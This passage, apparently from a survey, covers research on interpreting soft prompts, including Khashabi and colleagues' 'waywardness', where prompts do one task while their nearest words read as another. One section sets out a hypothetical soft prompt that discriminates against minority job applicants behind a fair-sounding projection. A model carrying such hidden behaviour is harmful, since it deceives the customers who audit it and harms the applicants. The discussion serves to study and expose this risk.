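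Their "Combination Hypothesis" is that some weighted sum is always at least as close to $v$ as the nearest single word. This is true almost by definition, because giving the nearest word a weight of 1 and all others 0 already meets the condition. In most models, a weighted sum can get much closer. BERT has 30,522 tokens but only 768 numbers per embedding, so there are normally infinitely many ways to write any vector exactly as a weighted sum, and the difficulty is choosing one. Even random vectors can be written this way, so the existence of a combination is no evidence that a prompt means anything.

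Ju and colleagues choose by minimising a loss with two parts:

$$\ell(r) = \|rE - v\| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x,w}\Big[r_w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(v,x),\, M(e_w,x)\big)\Big]$$

The first part measures how far the weighted sum is from the learned vector. The second part compares, for each word $w$, the model's output $M$ on a text $x$ when the prompt contains $v$ with its output when the prompt contains $w$ instead. It penalises a large weight $r_w$ when the two outputs differ. The constant $\gamma$, set to 0.09, balances the two parts. The method also keeps the weights positive, because negative amounts of a word would be confusing, and uses only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data.

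That last choice speeds up the search, but it also makes the readings look more relevant. If the candidate words all come from film reviews, the reading is more likely to include words about films, whatever the prompt does.

### What the mixtures recover

Ju and colleagues tested the method on three-vector prompts for BERT, trained with 100 examples per class. The tasks were classifying film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and product reviews (Amazon) by sentiment, and news by topic (AG News). They replaced the learned vectors with their readings and measured accuracy in per cent.

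| Prompt | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original learned vectors | 78.36 | 71.50 | 78.08 | 86.46 |
| Weighted combinations | 75.18 | 66.77 | 69.72 | 74.21 |
| Single nearest words | 49.86 | 50.12 | 50.06 | 49.55 |

The nearest words did no better than guessing on the three tasks with two classes. The combinations kept much of the original accuracy, although they lost 12 points on AG News. They were only slightly closer to the learned vectors than the nearest words, with an average squared distance of 0.0025 instead of 0.0026 on SST-2 and 0.0043 instead of 0.0047 on AG News. The improvement in accuracy therefore comes largely from the second part of the loss, which selects words for their effect on the task. Consistent with this, accuracy on SST-2 rose as Ju and colleagues increased $\gamma$.

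In another test, they kept only the five highest-weighted words for each vector and trained new weights for them. With 100 examples per class, these words reached 74.79% on SST-2, against 53.98% for the five nearest words and 57.11% for five random ones. On AG News, the nearest words again did worse than random words, by 14 points. The method therefore finds more useful words than nearest-word projection, but those words don't necessarily explain what the original vector was doing.

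Ju and colleagues tested the method on three prompts made of ordinary words, so the right answers were known. It gave six of the nine words more than 20% of the weight. "Exactly" and "drama" got little, but their near-synonyms "completely" and "film" got a lot. "Cat" received 1.32%, in a jumble of other words. Euclidean nearest-word projection would have recovered all nine, since each vector was a word's own embedding. Ju and colleagues explain that "cat" does not help with judging films, so the second part of the loss gives no guidance. The method can therefore miss a word that is in the prompt if the word does not affect the task.

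### Are the mixtures readable?

For one SST-2 vector, the nearest words were "of", "the", "is", "his" and "him". The combination gave the most weight to "quality", "drama", "dark" and "taste", which looks more like a prompt for reviews. The combination's advantage is less clear for AG News. One vector's nearest words included "National" and "2005", while its combination was mostly "Free" and "than". Ju and colleagues acknowledge that many of the words for this task are hard to understand.

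They used the word "taste" to look for shortcuts, cues that work on the benchmark but have little to do with the task. They added "The food tastes delicious" to negative film reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78.36% to 52.28%, and from 86.91% to 2.53% for a prompt trained on the full dataset. The prompt evidently responds to praise and criticism of anything, not just films. But the added sentences contain strong positive and negative words, which might mislead many classifiers. The test doesn't show that the reading identified the shortcut, because it has no comparison with sentences that lack the words in the reading.

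The best evidence that the weights capture something about words comes from moving prompts between models. Ju and colleagues took the weights they had found for BERT and applied them to the embedding tables of three other models, so only the choice of words and the amount of each carried over. Across four tasks and three models, the resulting prompts beat random prompts in all twelve cases and nearest words in eleven. Some of the margins were small. On Amazon reviews with RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, the transferred prompts reached 82.30%, compared with 79.88% for random prompts and 87.03% for the nearest words, the one case in which the nearest words did better.

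It is also unclear how a weighted sum of word embeddings affects a model's output. Ju and colleagues argue that adding embeddings is roughly equivalent to placing them side by side, because a linear layer applied to two joined vectors gives the sum of two separate results. But a Transformer keeps words at separate positions and can attend to each one individually, which it cannot do once their embeddings are added, so the sum of "quality" and "drama" need not have the same effect as the phrase "quality drama".

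These results come from one way of training prompts, tested on BERT and RoBERTa with a single random seed. No human raters judged the readings, and Ju and colleagues leave T5 and GPT models to future work. Passigan, Yohannes and Pereira (2023), in *Continuous Prompt Generation from Linear Combination of Discrete Prompt Embeddings*, instead build the prompt from word embeddings from the start. The weights are then known rather than inferred, though different weights could produce the same vector.

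## Why the nearest words need not say what a prompt does

Khashabi and colleagues showed that nearest-word projection can produce a clear sentence about the wrong task, so people may not notice that the reading has failed, as they would with gibberish. They trained soft prompts that classify film reviews or news stories almost as well as any others, but whose nearest words form an unrelated instruction or a line of computer code. They call this prompt waywardness.

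### The hypothesis

Take a frozen model, a task and a prompt length of $m$ vectors. Let $P^*$ be the best soft prompt of that length for the task, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the average loss on examples kept out of training. The waywardness hypothesis is that there is a small margin $\Delta$ such that, for any target text $T$ of $m$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde P$ meets two conditions:

$$\big|L_{\text{test}}(\tilde P) - L_{\text{test}}(P^*)\big| < \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{proj}(\tilde P) = T$$

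Here proj stands for nearest-word projection. The prompt $\tilde P$ does the task nearly as well as the best prompt, and its nearest words are exactly the target text.

The margin $\Delta$ may depend on the model, the task and the length, but not on the text. The same $\Delta$ has to cover a correct description of the task, a description of the opposite task and a random sentence. Khashabi and colleagues do not fix in advance how small the margin must be, so their experiments mainly measure it. The hypothesis also covers only whether a prompt like $\tilde P$ exists, not how often ordinary training ends at one.

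### Pulling a prompt towards a chosen text

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added one term to the usual loss:

$$L'(P) = L_{\text{train}}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - E_T\|^2}{m}$$

The first term is the task loss from ordinary prompt tuning. In the second, $E_T$ is the matrix of the target text's token embeddings, so the fraction is the squared distance between the prompt and the text, averaged over the $m$ positions. The constant $\gamma$ sets how heavily training weights closeness to the text against task performance. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives plain prompt tuning, while a very large $\gamma$ turns the prompt into the text, which does the task badly. Khashabi and colleagues found that 0.01 worked reasonably well for every dataset and text.

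The penalty uses Euclidean distance, but they read the finished prompts by dot product, so a vector close to its target word could still be read as a different word. They therefore checked the readings separately with a word-overlap score (F1) that ignores punctuation, articles and inflection. A score of 94% or more usually means at most one word is wrong.

### What the false readings cost

The experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification datasets. These were SST-2, AG News, SST-5 (film reviews graded on a five-point scale), Subj (sentences labelled as subjective or objective) and TREC (questions sorted by the type of answer they need). None of the 62 target texts described these tasks. Thirty-two were instructions for other tasks, and thirty were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.

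Khashabi and colleagues trained 930 prompts, using three random seeds for each combination of dataset and text. They compared these with prompts of the same length trained without the penalty. Both kinds started at the embeddings of the target text.

| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Relative loss (%) | Word overlap with target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
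| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AG News | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

On four datasets, the overlap was at least 94%, with a relative accuracy loss of 2% or less. TREC was the exception, possibly because prompts for it are hard to learn. These averages fall slightly short of the exact match the hypothesis requires, but a larger $\gamma$ brought the overlap close to 100% on SST-2 and AG News while accuracy fell by less than 1%.

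One AG News prompt projected, word for word, to an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion, yet it classified 89.2% of the news stories correctly. An SST-5 prompt projected to a C++ function that keeps a number within limits. That prompt's accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as the average without the penalty.

The few mismatched words are sometimes informative. In one SST-5 prompt, "passive sheep" in the target became "terrible sheep", and in a version of the C++ function, "terrible" replaced a comma. "Terrible" is an SST-5 label, and both prompts were more accurate than the versions that matched their targets completely. Lester and colleagues likewise found labels among the nearest words in T5. But "Messi" and "GoPro" also appeared as mismatches, and they have no obvious connection to the tasks.

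Instructions for other tasks reduce accuracy more than random sentences do on all five datasets, for example by 3.3% against 0.7% on SST-5. Perhaps an instruction's embeddings still influence GPT-2 a little, and training has to counteract this influence. If so, the influence is too weak to stop the prompt from doing a different task.

Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and used them as targets. Prompts kept near these descriptions did no better than prompts kept near irrelevant texts, with average relative losses of 1.6% and 1.4% respectively. With the true descriptions, the loss was largest on Subj, at 4.1%.

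On AG News, prompts near a true description reached 90.4%, three points more than those near irrelevant texts. The descriptions may have been better starting points, or they may have differed in length from the irrelevant texts. Prompts that started from the same descriptions but were optimised without the penalty reached 91.8%, so the pull towards a true description brought no benefit of its own.

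### Prompt length and model size

False readings were hard to achieve with very short prompts. With four vectors, the word overlap on AG News fell below 60%, while with 14 or more it was close to 100% with little loss of accuracy. The penalty for moving away from the target text is an average over positions, so moving one vector a given distance adds fourteen times as much to it in a four-vector prompt as in a 56-vector one. The vectors in short prompts left their target words despite this stronger penalty, presumably because each had to contribute more to the task.

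Waywardness was easier to produce in larger models. On SST-2, with the overlap above 98%, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). Even the largest is tiny by current standards, so extending this trend to today's models is a guess. Still, the trend suggests that a bigger model won't make the nearest words more reliable.

### Why there is room near every word

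Part of the explanation is geometric. Let $r$ be the distance from a word's embedding to the closest embedding of any other word. Any vector less than $r/2$ from the word's embedding is more than $r/2$ from every other word's embedding, so that word is its nearest. Infinitely many vectors lie this close, and all of them are read as the same word. Khashabi and colleagues prove that this holds for every word under any distance metric.

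The dot product isn't a true distance, but the result also holds for it, with one exception. If a word has the highest dot product with $v$, it still has the highest when $v$ doubles in length or turns very slightly, so infinitely many vectors share that word. The exception is a word whose embedding is a weighted average of other words' embeddings. Its dot product with any vector is the same weighted average of their dot products, so it can never be higher than all of them. If the vocabulary contains such a word, the hypothesis fails for texts that include it, at least when one reads prompts by dot product.

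The space around each word doesn't by itself explain why a prompt can act differently from its nearest words, because all the vectors in that space might affect the model in the same way. Khashabi and colleagues argue that they don't, because the network is deep. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, and every later layer can build on small differences in the input. In support, they cite theoretical work on deep networks and their own results for larger models. But those models are wider as well as deeper, so we can't use the results to separate the effect of depth from the effect of having more dimensions.

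A rough calculation shows why the number of dimensions could matter. Suppose a prompt has $N$ numbers and training shifts each by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. If $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th number, then to a first approximation

$$\text{reduction in loss} \approx \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{N}|g_i|, \qquad \text{distance moved} = \epsilon\sqrt{N}$$

If the gradients are of similar size, the reduction in loss grows in proportion to $N$, but the distance grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. A 14-vector prompt for GPT-2 Large has 17,920 numbers, and the square root of 17,920 is about 134. Many tiny changes can therefore have a large combined effect while every vector stays close to its word.

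### The argument against nearest-word readings

We can now set out the argument one premise at a time.

1. Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word.
2. The model computes its output from the vector, and the nearest word is not part of its input.
3. Vectors with the same nearest word can make the model do different things.
4. So the nearest words do not determine what a prompt does.

The geometry above establishes premise 1, and premise 2 describes how a soft prompt works. Neither depends on whether the model has a decoder, so both hold for CLIP as well as T5.

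Premise 3 needs evidence, because different inputs can produce the same output. Khashabi and colleagues provide it for GPT-2. They used the same 62 texts for all five datasets, so prompts with nearly identical nearest words did five different tasks. They did not test T5 or CLIP, but they expect similar results in other models with an embedding table. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* that a small change to any existing word's embedding can be enough to make an image model depict an arbitrary concept.

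This argument only rules out inferring a prompt's behaviour from its nearest words alone. If a vector is exactly a word's embedding, that word is the model's actual input. Otherwise, the nearest words might still describe the behaviour correctly more often than chance.

### Do ordinary prompts mislead?

A defender of nearest words can accept all of this and still object that Khashabi and colleagues built their prompts to mislead. Ordinary training has no penalty pulling a prompt towards a false text, so perhaps a reader can usually trust the nearest words of prompts trained in the ordinary way.

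The nearest words do sometimes describe what a vector does. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes learned vectors that make a language model answer in a certain language or keep to a certain length. The word nearest to the vector for French was "French", and the vectors for length were nearest to matching numbers such as "50" and "70". But each vector had started as the average embedding of the words in a written instruction, and the paper attributes the readable neighbours to that starting point.

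If the nearest words showed what a prompt does, successful prompts for the same task should have similar nearest words wherever training began. Khashabi and colleagues note that ordinary training produces different prompts from different random starts. In *Task Prompt Vectors*, Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024) trained prompts for each task from three random starts, using T5-base and two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On most tasks the prompts performed about equally well, but they did not end up in the same place in the embedding space.

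Next, they took the change that training had made from one start and added it to another:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{start 2}} + \big(P_{\text{trained 1}} - P_{\text{start 1}}\big)$$

In the two chat models, the new prompts scored within 0.4 points of the originals on all 13 tasks. In T5-base, scores stayed within one point on eight of eleven tasks, but fell from 90.8 to 83.0 on paraphrase detection (MRPC) and from 95.5 to 26.5 on TREC, and rose by 13 points on a third task.

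So the same change can often do the same job when applied to different starting tokens. Belanec and colleagues did not look up the nearest words, but Zhang and colleagues found that the starting tokens usually remain the nearest after training. Where that holds, the original and new prompts do the same task but have different nearest words. It might not hold for Belanec and colleagues' prompts. If the change is much larger than the starting embeddings, both prompts could have similar nearest words.

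Zhang and colleagues' own prompts give more direct evidence. They studied a mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS in detail, and it was not designed to mislead. Its vectors barely changed direction during training (their cosine similarity with the starting tokens was 0.999), and most kept the same nearest word. Yet the trained prompt closed most of the gap to the model with extra mathematical training, while the random starting tokens closed only 2% of it.

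*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* has an even simpler example. In a small experiment, four prompts of ten vectors each made a language model add or multiply numbers without any written instruction. Each operation had one prompt for one-digit numbers and one for two-digit numbers, and the model answered correctly between 86% and 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, so a reader could not tell from it that the prompts were about arithmetic or which ones were for multiplication.

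The same paper's detailed results also weaken its argument that the nearest words can replace the vectors in its object-detection prompts. The learned prompts raised the average score from 8.9 to 13.1, while replacing them with their nearest text tokens raised it only to 9.9, about a quarter of the gain. On the six datasets where the replacement still beat having no prompt, it kept about a third of the gain.

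The objection is therefore right that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a fluent sentence about the wrong task unless it started from one. When it fails, the nearest words are usually left over from the start or have no clear relation to the task. But this doesn't make the readings trustworthy, because training can leave a plausible word in place as well as an irrelevant one.

### Hiding a harmful prompt

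Khashabi and colleagues worry about developers who use a projection to reassure their customers. In their example, a company offers a soft prompt that supposedly ranks job applicants by merit but disadvantages a minority group. The company shows its customers the nearest words, which describe a fair ranking. The customers test the prompt on a few applications, none from the affected group, and find nothing wrong.

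This scenario is hypothetical. Khashabi and colleagues did not build it, but their objective would allow it, since the task loss could reward discriminatory rankings while the penalty pulled the prompt towards a fair description. Nobody has tested how well this would work for a prompt that behaves as described on most inputs and differently on a few. The prompts in their experiment always did a task other than the one described, which a customer would notice at once.

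It could also happen by accident. Suppose a developer starts a prompt from the words "rank these applicants by merit" and trains it on a company's past hiring decisions, which were biased. Training may encode the bias in the prompt without changing its nearest words. The developer would then report those harmless words in good faith, although they describe only the prompt's starting point.

Replacing the vectors with their nearest words wouldn't reliably expose the problem either. The written instruction and the soft prompt could give similar rankings except for applicants from the affected group, so the customer would need to include such applicants in the test. With those applicants included, the customer could detect the discrimination by running the soft prompt alone. A fluent reading is, if anything, a reason to ask how the developer trained the prompt, because ordinary training from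 a random start seldom produces one. Training a prompt to have readable nearest words does not by itself make those words an accurate description of what the prompt does.

In 2021, Khashabi and colleagues described a possible future in which companies rely on soft prompts. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues describe in 2026 come close to this. A single prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 tests, and users can combine prompts by placing them one after another. Zhang and colleagues warn that such prompts could make specialised behaviour easier to distribute, including behaviour that needs a safety evaluation, and that freezing the model does not guarantee it stays safe with a prompt attached. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones, and four of their prompts together raised the score from 80.4% to 88.2%. But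 they note that this result covers only refusals on the requests in the test, and they recommend evaluating prompts both alone and in combination before release.

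## Where optimised embeddings end up

Gradient descent can give a soft prompt a low loss, but it does not lead the vectors to any particular place in the embedding space. Some researchers have found effective vectors far from every word, and others have found them right beside words with unrelated meanings. Where the vectors end up depends largely on the training setup.

### Far from every word

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warn that reading soft prompts as text may therefore be misleading. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that tokens are so sparse in the embedding space that a learned vector will probably be far from the nearest one, which partly explains the separation.

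*How do Textual Inversion tokens destroy prompts?* (2024), a community article on Hugging Face, describes a vector learned for a cat toy by textual inversion. Its length (norm) was 3.1, compared with an average of 0.385 for the token embeddings. Given the prompt "A $S_*$ next to a man with a friend", Stable Diffusion seemed to ignore the man and his friend and draw the toy instead. People often suspect that the vector's length causes this.

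There is an objection, which the article itself raises. CLIP's text encoder applies layer normalisation to its output just before the image generator receives it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed. Scaling $x$ to eight times its length also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by eight, so the result stays the same. The generator may therefore receive no information about the length of $x$.

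But the length can matter before that point. Each layer of the encoder computes an update from a normalised copy of the vector and adds it to the original. The update is about the same size whether the original is long or short, so it turns a long vector less. An update of length 0.385, at right angles to the vector, would turn an average token embedding, which has the same length, by 45 degrees, but would turn a vector of length 3.1 by only 7 degrees. A very long vector could pass through the encoder with its direction almost unchanged.

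In the article's test, the vector's direction mattered more than its length. Shrinking the vector to a length of 0.385 made the picture slightly worse, and the picture still did not follow the rest of the prompt. When the author rotated the shortened vector halfway towards the embedding of the start marker, every sign of the toy disappeared. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists heightened sensitivity to changes in direction as a property of soft prompts. The article covers one vector and judges the pictures by eye, so it shows that textual inversion sometimes produces very long vectors, but not how often, or whether they need to be long.

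### Beside any word

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, instead forced learned vectors to stay close to words. They used three models with text encoders: Stable Diffusion 2.1, a CLIP classifier, and OWL-v2, which locates objects in a picture from a text description. They picked 40 concepts, including a sombrero, a donut and one specific toy duck, and trained on eight pictures of each.

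Every training run started at the embedding $e_a$ of an anchor word $a$ and had to keep the learned vector $v$ within a set distance of it:

$$\frac{\|v - e_a\|}{\min_{w \neq a}\|e_w - e_a\|} \le \delta$$

The denominator is the distance from the anchor to the closest other word. With $\delta = 0.1$, the vector can move at most a tenth of that distance from the anchor, and with $\delta = 1$ it can move as far as the neighbouring word. If a gradient step took the vector past the boundary, the training program moved it back to the boundary. When $\delta$ is below 0.5, the anchor remains the nearest word, for the geometric reason given in the previous section. Forty concepts, ten anchors, three models and four values of $\delta$ (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1) give 4,800 learned embeddings.

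Performance levelled off at $\delta = 0.5$ in all three models. To perform well, the vectors had to move some distance from the anchor, but they could stay close enough that a reader would still identify them as the anchor. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

The choice of anchor word also made no measurable difference. At $\delta = 0.5$, vectors next to the concept's own name did no better than vectors next to unrelated words. This is surprising because training next to an unrelated word has to override what the model normally does with that word, while training next to the concept's name could leave that behaviour unchanged.

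However, the score for generated pictures was coarse. A separate CLIP model had to recognise which of ten concepts a picture showed, so any recognisable sombrero counted as correct. Equal scores therefore don't show that a vector next to "strawberry" captures the details of one particular hat as well as a vector next to "hat" does. Still, some of the published examples show nearly identical pictures generated from vectors next to different anchors.

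### How a small shift changes the whole picture

Trabucco and colleagues looked for where in the encoder the meaning changes by stopping it after fewer layers and generating images from the output with Stable Diffusion. They used a vector that lay close to "strawberry" but had been optimised to produce a sombrero. Output from the early layers produced strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only towards the end of the 24 layers. Plots of the pooled state showed the same late change for other concepts, with points clustered by anchor word up to layer 16 and separated by target concept by layer 24.

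Trabucco and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone uses gradients to find a tiny change to an input that completely alters a model's output. The early layers produce strawberries because the input is almost the embedding of "strawberry". Later layers amplify the small difference until it determines the picture. Khashabi and colleagues had suggested that depth makes this possible, and here the amplification is visible across the layers.

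Something similar may occur in language models. In *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), written prompts visibly changed the representations in the middle layers, but soft prompts did not. Soft prompts instead made the task's categories easier to separate in the later layers. The mathematics prompt that Zhang and colleagues studied fits this pattern less well, because the model attended to it mainly in early layers. The two results could be consistent if information enters early and takes effect late, but the studies measured different things in different models.

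### Words transfer between models and learned vectors do not

If a learned vector worked like a new word, it should be possible to translate it into another model's embedding space, as one can with real words. Trabucco and colleagues tested this with a linear map $T$, fitted to more than 40,000 words that two models share:

$$T = \arg\min_{T}\ \sum_w \|x_w - T y_w\|^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the embedding of word $w$ in the first model and $x_w$ is its embedding in the second. For real words not used to fit the map, the translated embeddings performed almost as well as the second model's own in nearly every case.

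Learned vectors usually lost much of their effect when transferred to a new task, even without a limit on distance. Those trained for detection never reached more than 30% of the performance of vectors trained directly for the new task. Vectors trained for classification did best, reaching up to 84% when transferred to picture generation. They could produce common things such as a horse, but not the details of an individual object. This fits their training loss, which only required telling classes apart.

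The linear map itself suggests why the transfer fails. Write the learned vector as $v = e_a + d$, where $d$ is the shift that training added to the anchor. Then

$$T v = T e_a + T d$$

The term $T e_a$ is close to the anchor's embedding in the second model. The shift $d$ worked in the first model because that model's layers amplify it. The second model has different layers, so there is no reason to expect $Td$ to have the same effect. Trabucco and colleagues found that the late separation by concept no longer appeared in the second model's encoder. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network, which is more flexible, gave slightly worse results.

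The map can also work for vectors that aren't exactly words. When Trabucco and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of real words, the noisy vectors transferred about as well as the words themselves. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per number, the noise would shift a 768-number embedding by about 0.28, which is large compared with the average token embedding length of 0.385 in the Hugging Face example. Random shifts leave a word's meaning intact in both models, but training searches for the rare shifts that change it in only one of them.

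### The starting point, the step size and the constraints

The findings of Bailey and colleagues and of Trabucco and colleagues would conflict only if each task had a single good solution. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, tested this with Llama 3.2 1B by drawing the starting vectors from different distributions. One was a simple distribution centred on zero, another matched the mean and spread of the token embeddings, and a third avoided the region where tokens are densest. They trained prompts of 20 vectors, mainly for answering questions about a passage.

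In experiments by Sedov and colleagues, some of the trained vectors ended up among the token embeddings and others far outside, depending on the starting distribution and the learning rate. The final quality was the same wherever they ended up, though prompts that started far away took longer to reach it. The paper shows the positions mostly in two-dimensional plots, where points that overlap can be far apart in the full space, which has many more dimensions. The finding of equal quality doesn't rely on these plots, but it may not hold for every model. Lester and colleagues found that the starting point affected performance in their smaller T5 models.

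The learning rate limits how far a vector can move. Trabucco and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent that typically changes each number by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With their rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, no number could move much more than 0.1. Sedov and colleagues used rates up to 0.005, which allows fifty times the movement per step. Zhang and colleagues' prompts for six models also moved very different distances, yet training succeeded in all six.

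Learned vectors converge to a low loss, but many different vectors give a low loss, and the training set-up determines which of them training reaches. Unconstrained training from a random start can end far from any word's embedding, while training that starts at a word and uses small steps or a distance limit ends near that word. A vector near a word can still be off-distribution, because real text gives the model only exact rows of the embedding table. The model never received a vector even a tenth of the way from one word to the next while it was learning language.

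Training may also arrange a prompt's vectors in a characteristic way relative to one another. Huang and colleagues treated the vectors as a cloud of points and measured the distance at which neighbouring points join into clusters. The average joining distance correlated strongly (0.87) with accuracy on mathematics problems. They interpret this as a more stable and compact structure, but a larger joining distance means that the points are further apart. Their vectors started in a tight cluster, so if the vectors spread out while accuracy improved, distance and accuracy would correlate even if the arrangement had no effect.

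### A mathematics prompt that written instructions did not match

We can't tell from the position of learned vectors whether some text could have the same effect, because a suitable wording might exist far from them. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Zhang and colleagues' 256-vector prompt for GPT-OSS.

The expert (the version with extra reinforcement learning), the base model and the base model with the prompt each solved 100 new problems twice. Zhang and colleagues then ran all three on the same solutions and compared their predictions for the next token at every position. On the expert's solutions, the average KL divergence between the base model and the expert was 0.225, and the prompt lowered it to 0.030, which is the 86.8% reduction mentioned earlier. The reduction was almost as large on solutions that the base model had written, so it did not depend on the expert's style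 of text.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the soft prompt with ordinary instructions to test whether words could produce the same habit of checking results. An instruction to question and check each intermediate result closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer one, which also asked for a second method and for edge cases, closed 1.6%. A neutral request to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%, so asking for checks added at most one percentage point. Raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to high closed none of the gap.

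Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". I think this goes further than their evidence. They tried three instructions and did not search for better ones. They also used KL divergence to measure how closely the model's predictions matched the expert's, but did not report how many problems the model solved with each instruction. A model that follows an instruction to check its work may do so in different words from the expert, which would raise the KL divergence even though the instruction had worked.

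They also tested how the prompt acts by controlling which parts of the text could attend to it. When only the answer tokens could, 80% of the improvement remained, compared with 33% when only the input, including the problem, could. The prompt therefore acts mainly while the model is writing the answer, and less while it is processing the problem. Different answer tokens also took different information from the prompt. When they all received the same average of that information at one layer, the 80% fell to 28%. These figures come from one prompt and have no confidence intervals.

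In a separate comparison, a prompt of only two vectors recovered 51% of the expert's gain in accuracy, which two words would be unlikely to do. A prompt of 32 vectors recovered 90%.

"This prompt makes the model check its intermediate results" is still a good plain-English description of the prompt, but it doesn't work as a substitute for it. Zhang and colleagues arrived at that description by studying the model's output, because they couldn't read the vectors.

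### What a prompt can change in a frozen model

Theory gives some idea of what learned embeddings can do that words cannot. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that if a model always picks its most probable next token, a prompt of one real token can produce at most as many different texts as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A learned vector can take infinitely many values, and they construct a Transformer in which choosing the value of one such vector is enough to produce any text of a given length.

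The difference is larger when the output also depends on a user's input. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model should answer each one-token input with one token. There are $3^3 = 27$ ways to assign answers to inputs, but only three possible one-token prompts. In another constructed Transformer, one learned vector can select any of the 27, because the vector contains the whole list of answers and the model looks up the one for the given input.

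Real models can use some of the extra capacity, although they aren't built to read such lists. The 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-7B, used one at a time as prompts, led to 24,426 different continuations. By changing a single learned vector, Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, without trying to find them all. No single token produces at least some of these, although a longer text might.

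A soft prompt also has limits, which come from the way attention works. Suppose a model with a causal mask reads one prompt vector followed by a user's text. Without the prompt, position $i$ gives position $j$ the attention weight $w_{i,j}$, and the layer's output at $i$ is $y_i$. If position $i$ now gives a share $a_i$ of its attention to the prompt, the new weights and output are

$$w'_{i,j} = (1-a_i)\,w_{i,j}, \qquad y'_i = (1-a_i)\,y_i + a_i u$$

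The vector $u$ depends on the prompt and not on the user's text. If 60% of a word's attention goes to one word and 30% to another, adding a prompt that receives half of the attention reduces those shares to 30% and 15%, so their ratio is still two to one. Within that layer, the prompt can only shrink the original output and add a fixed vector to it. The added vector can change attention in later layers, but less freely than changing the model's weights could.

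Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with small Transformers, using prefix tuning, which puts learned vectors into every layer and can do everything a soft prompt can.

| What the model had learned | New task | Accuracy with learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting digits in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of the four | 90% or more |
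| The same four tasks | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 1% |

Training all the weights taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. On the counting task, LoRA reached 92% with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix. The learned vectors could select and combine skills the model already had, but did not add a new one.

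These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. Their formulas also assume that the prompt's states don't depend on the user's text, which is true when the prompt comes first in a model with a causal mask. T5's encoder has no such mask, so after the first layer the user's text can change the prompt's states, and the vector $u$ is no longer fixed.

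If learned vectors mostly select existing skills, words might select them too, because the model may have learned a name for the skill. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several language models three solved examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, and asked them to solve another. Adding the word "XOR" raised accuracy much more than adding an explanation of the operation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor an explanation helped, perhaps because the name is about fifteen times rarer in text. An accurate description can therefore be a poor prompt even when a single word works well, so the failure of instructions like those of Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule out a better wording.

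### When no wording would do

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied a case simple enough to answer the question exactly. They trained networks to predict tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random for each sequence. After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, the best possible prediction is a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for heads. They then looked for a prompt that would make the network predict as if every sequence came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

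A hard prompt here is a series of coin tosses. The prediction should be 20%, but six tosses with one head give 2/8, or 25%, and six with none give 12.5%. Eight tosses with one head give exactly 20%, but the network would still change its estimate too readily as new tosses came in. Only a long series would make it settle on 20%. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 hard prompts of six tosses and found that none was optimal, whereas a soft prompt of six vectors was.

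They show that, for an ideal predictor, a good enough hard prompt always exists if the target is a single task covered by the training data. This prompt may have to be much longer than the soft prompt. It may also consist of examples, such as a long series of tosses, rather than a description of the task.

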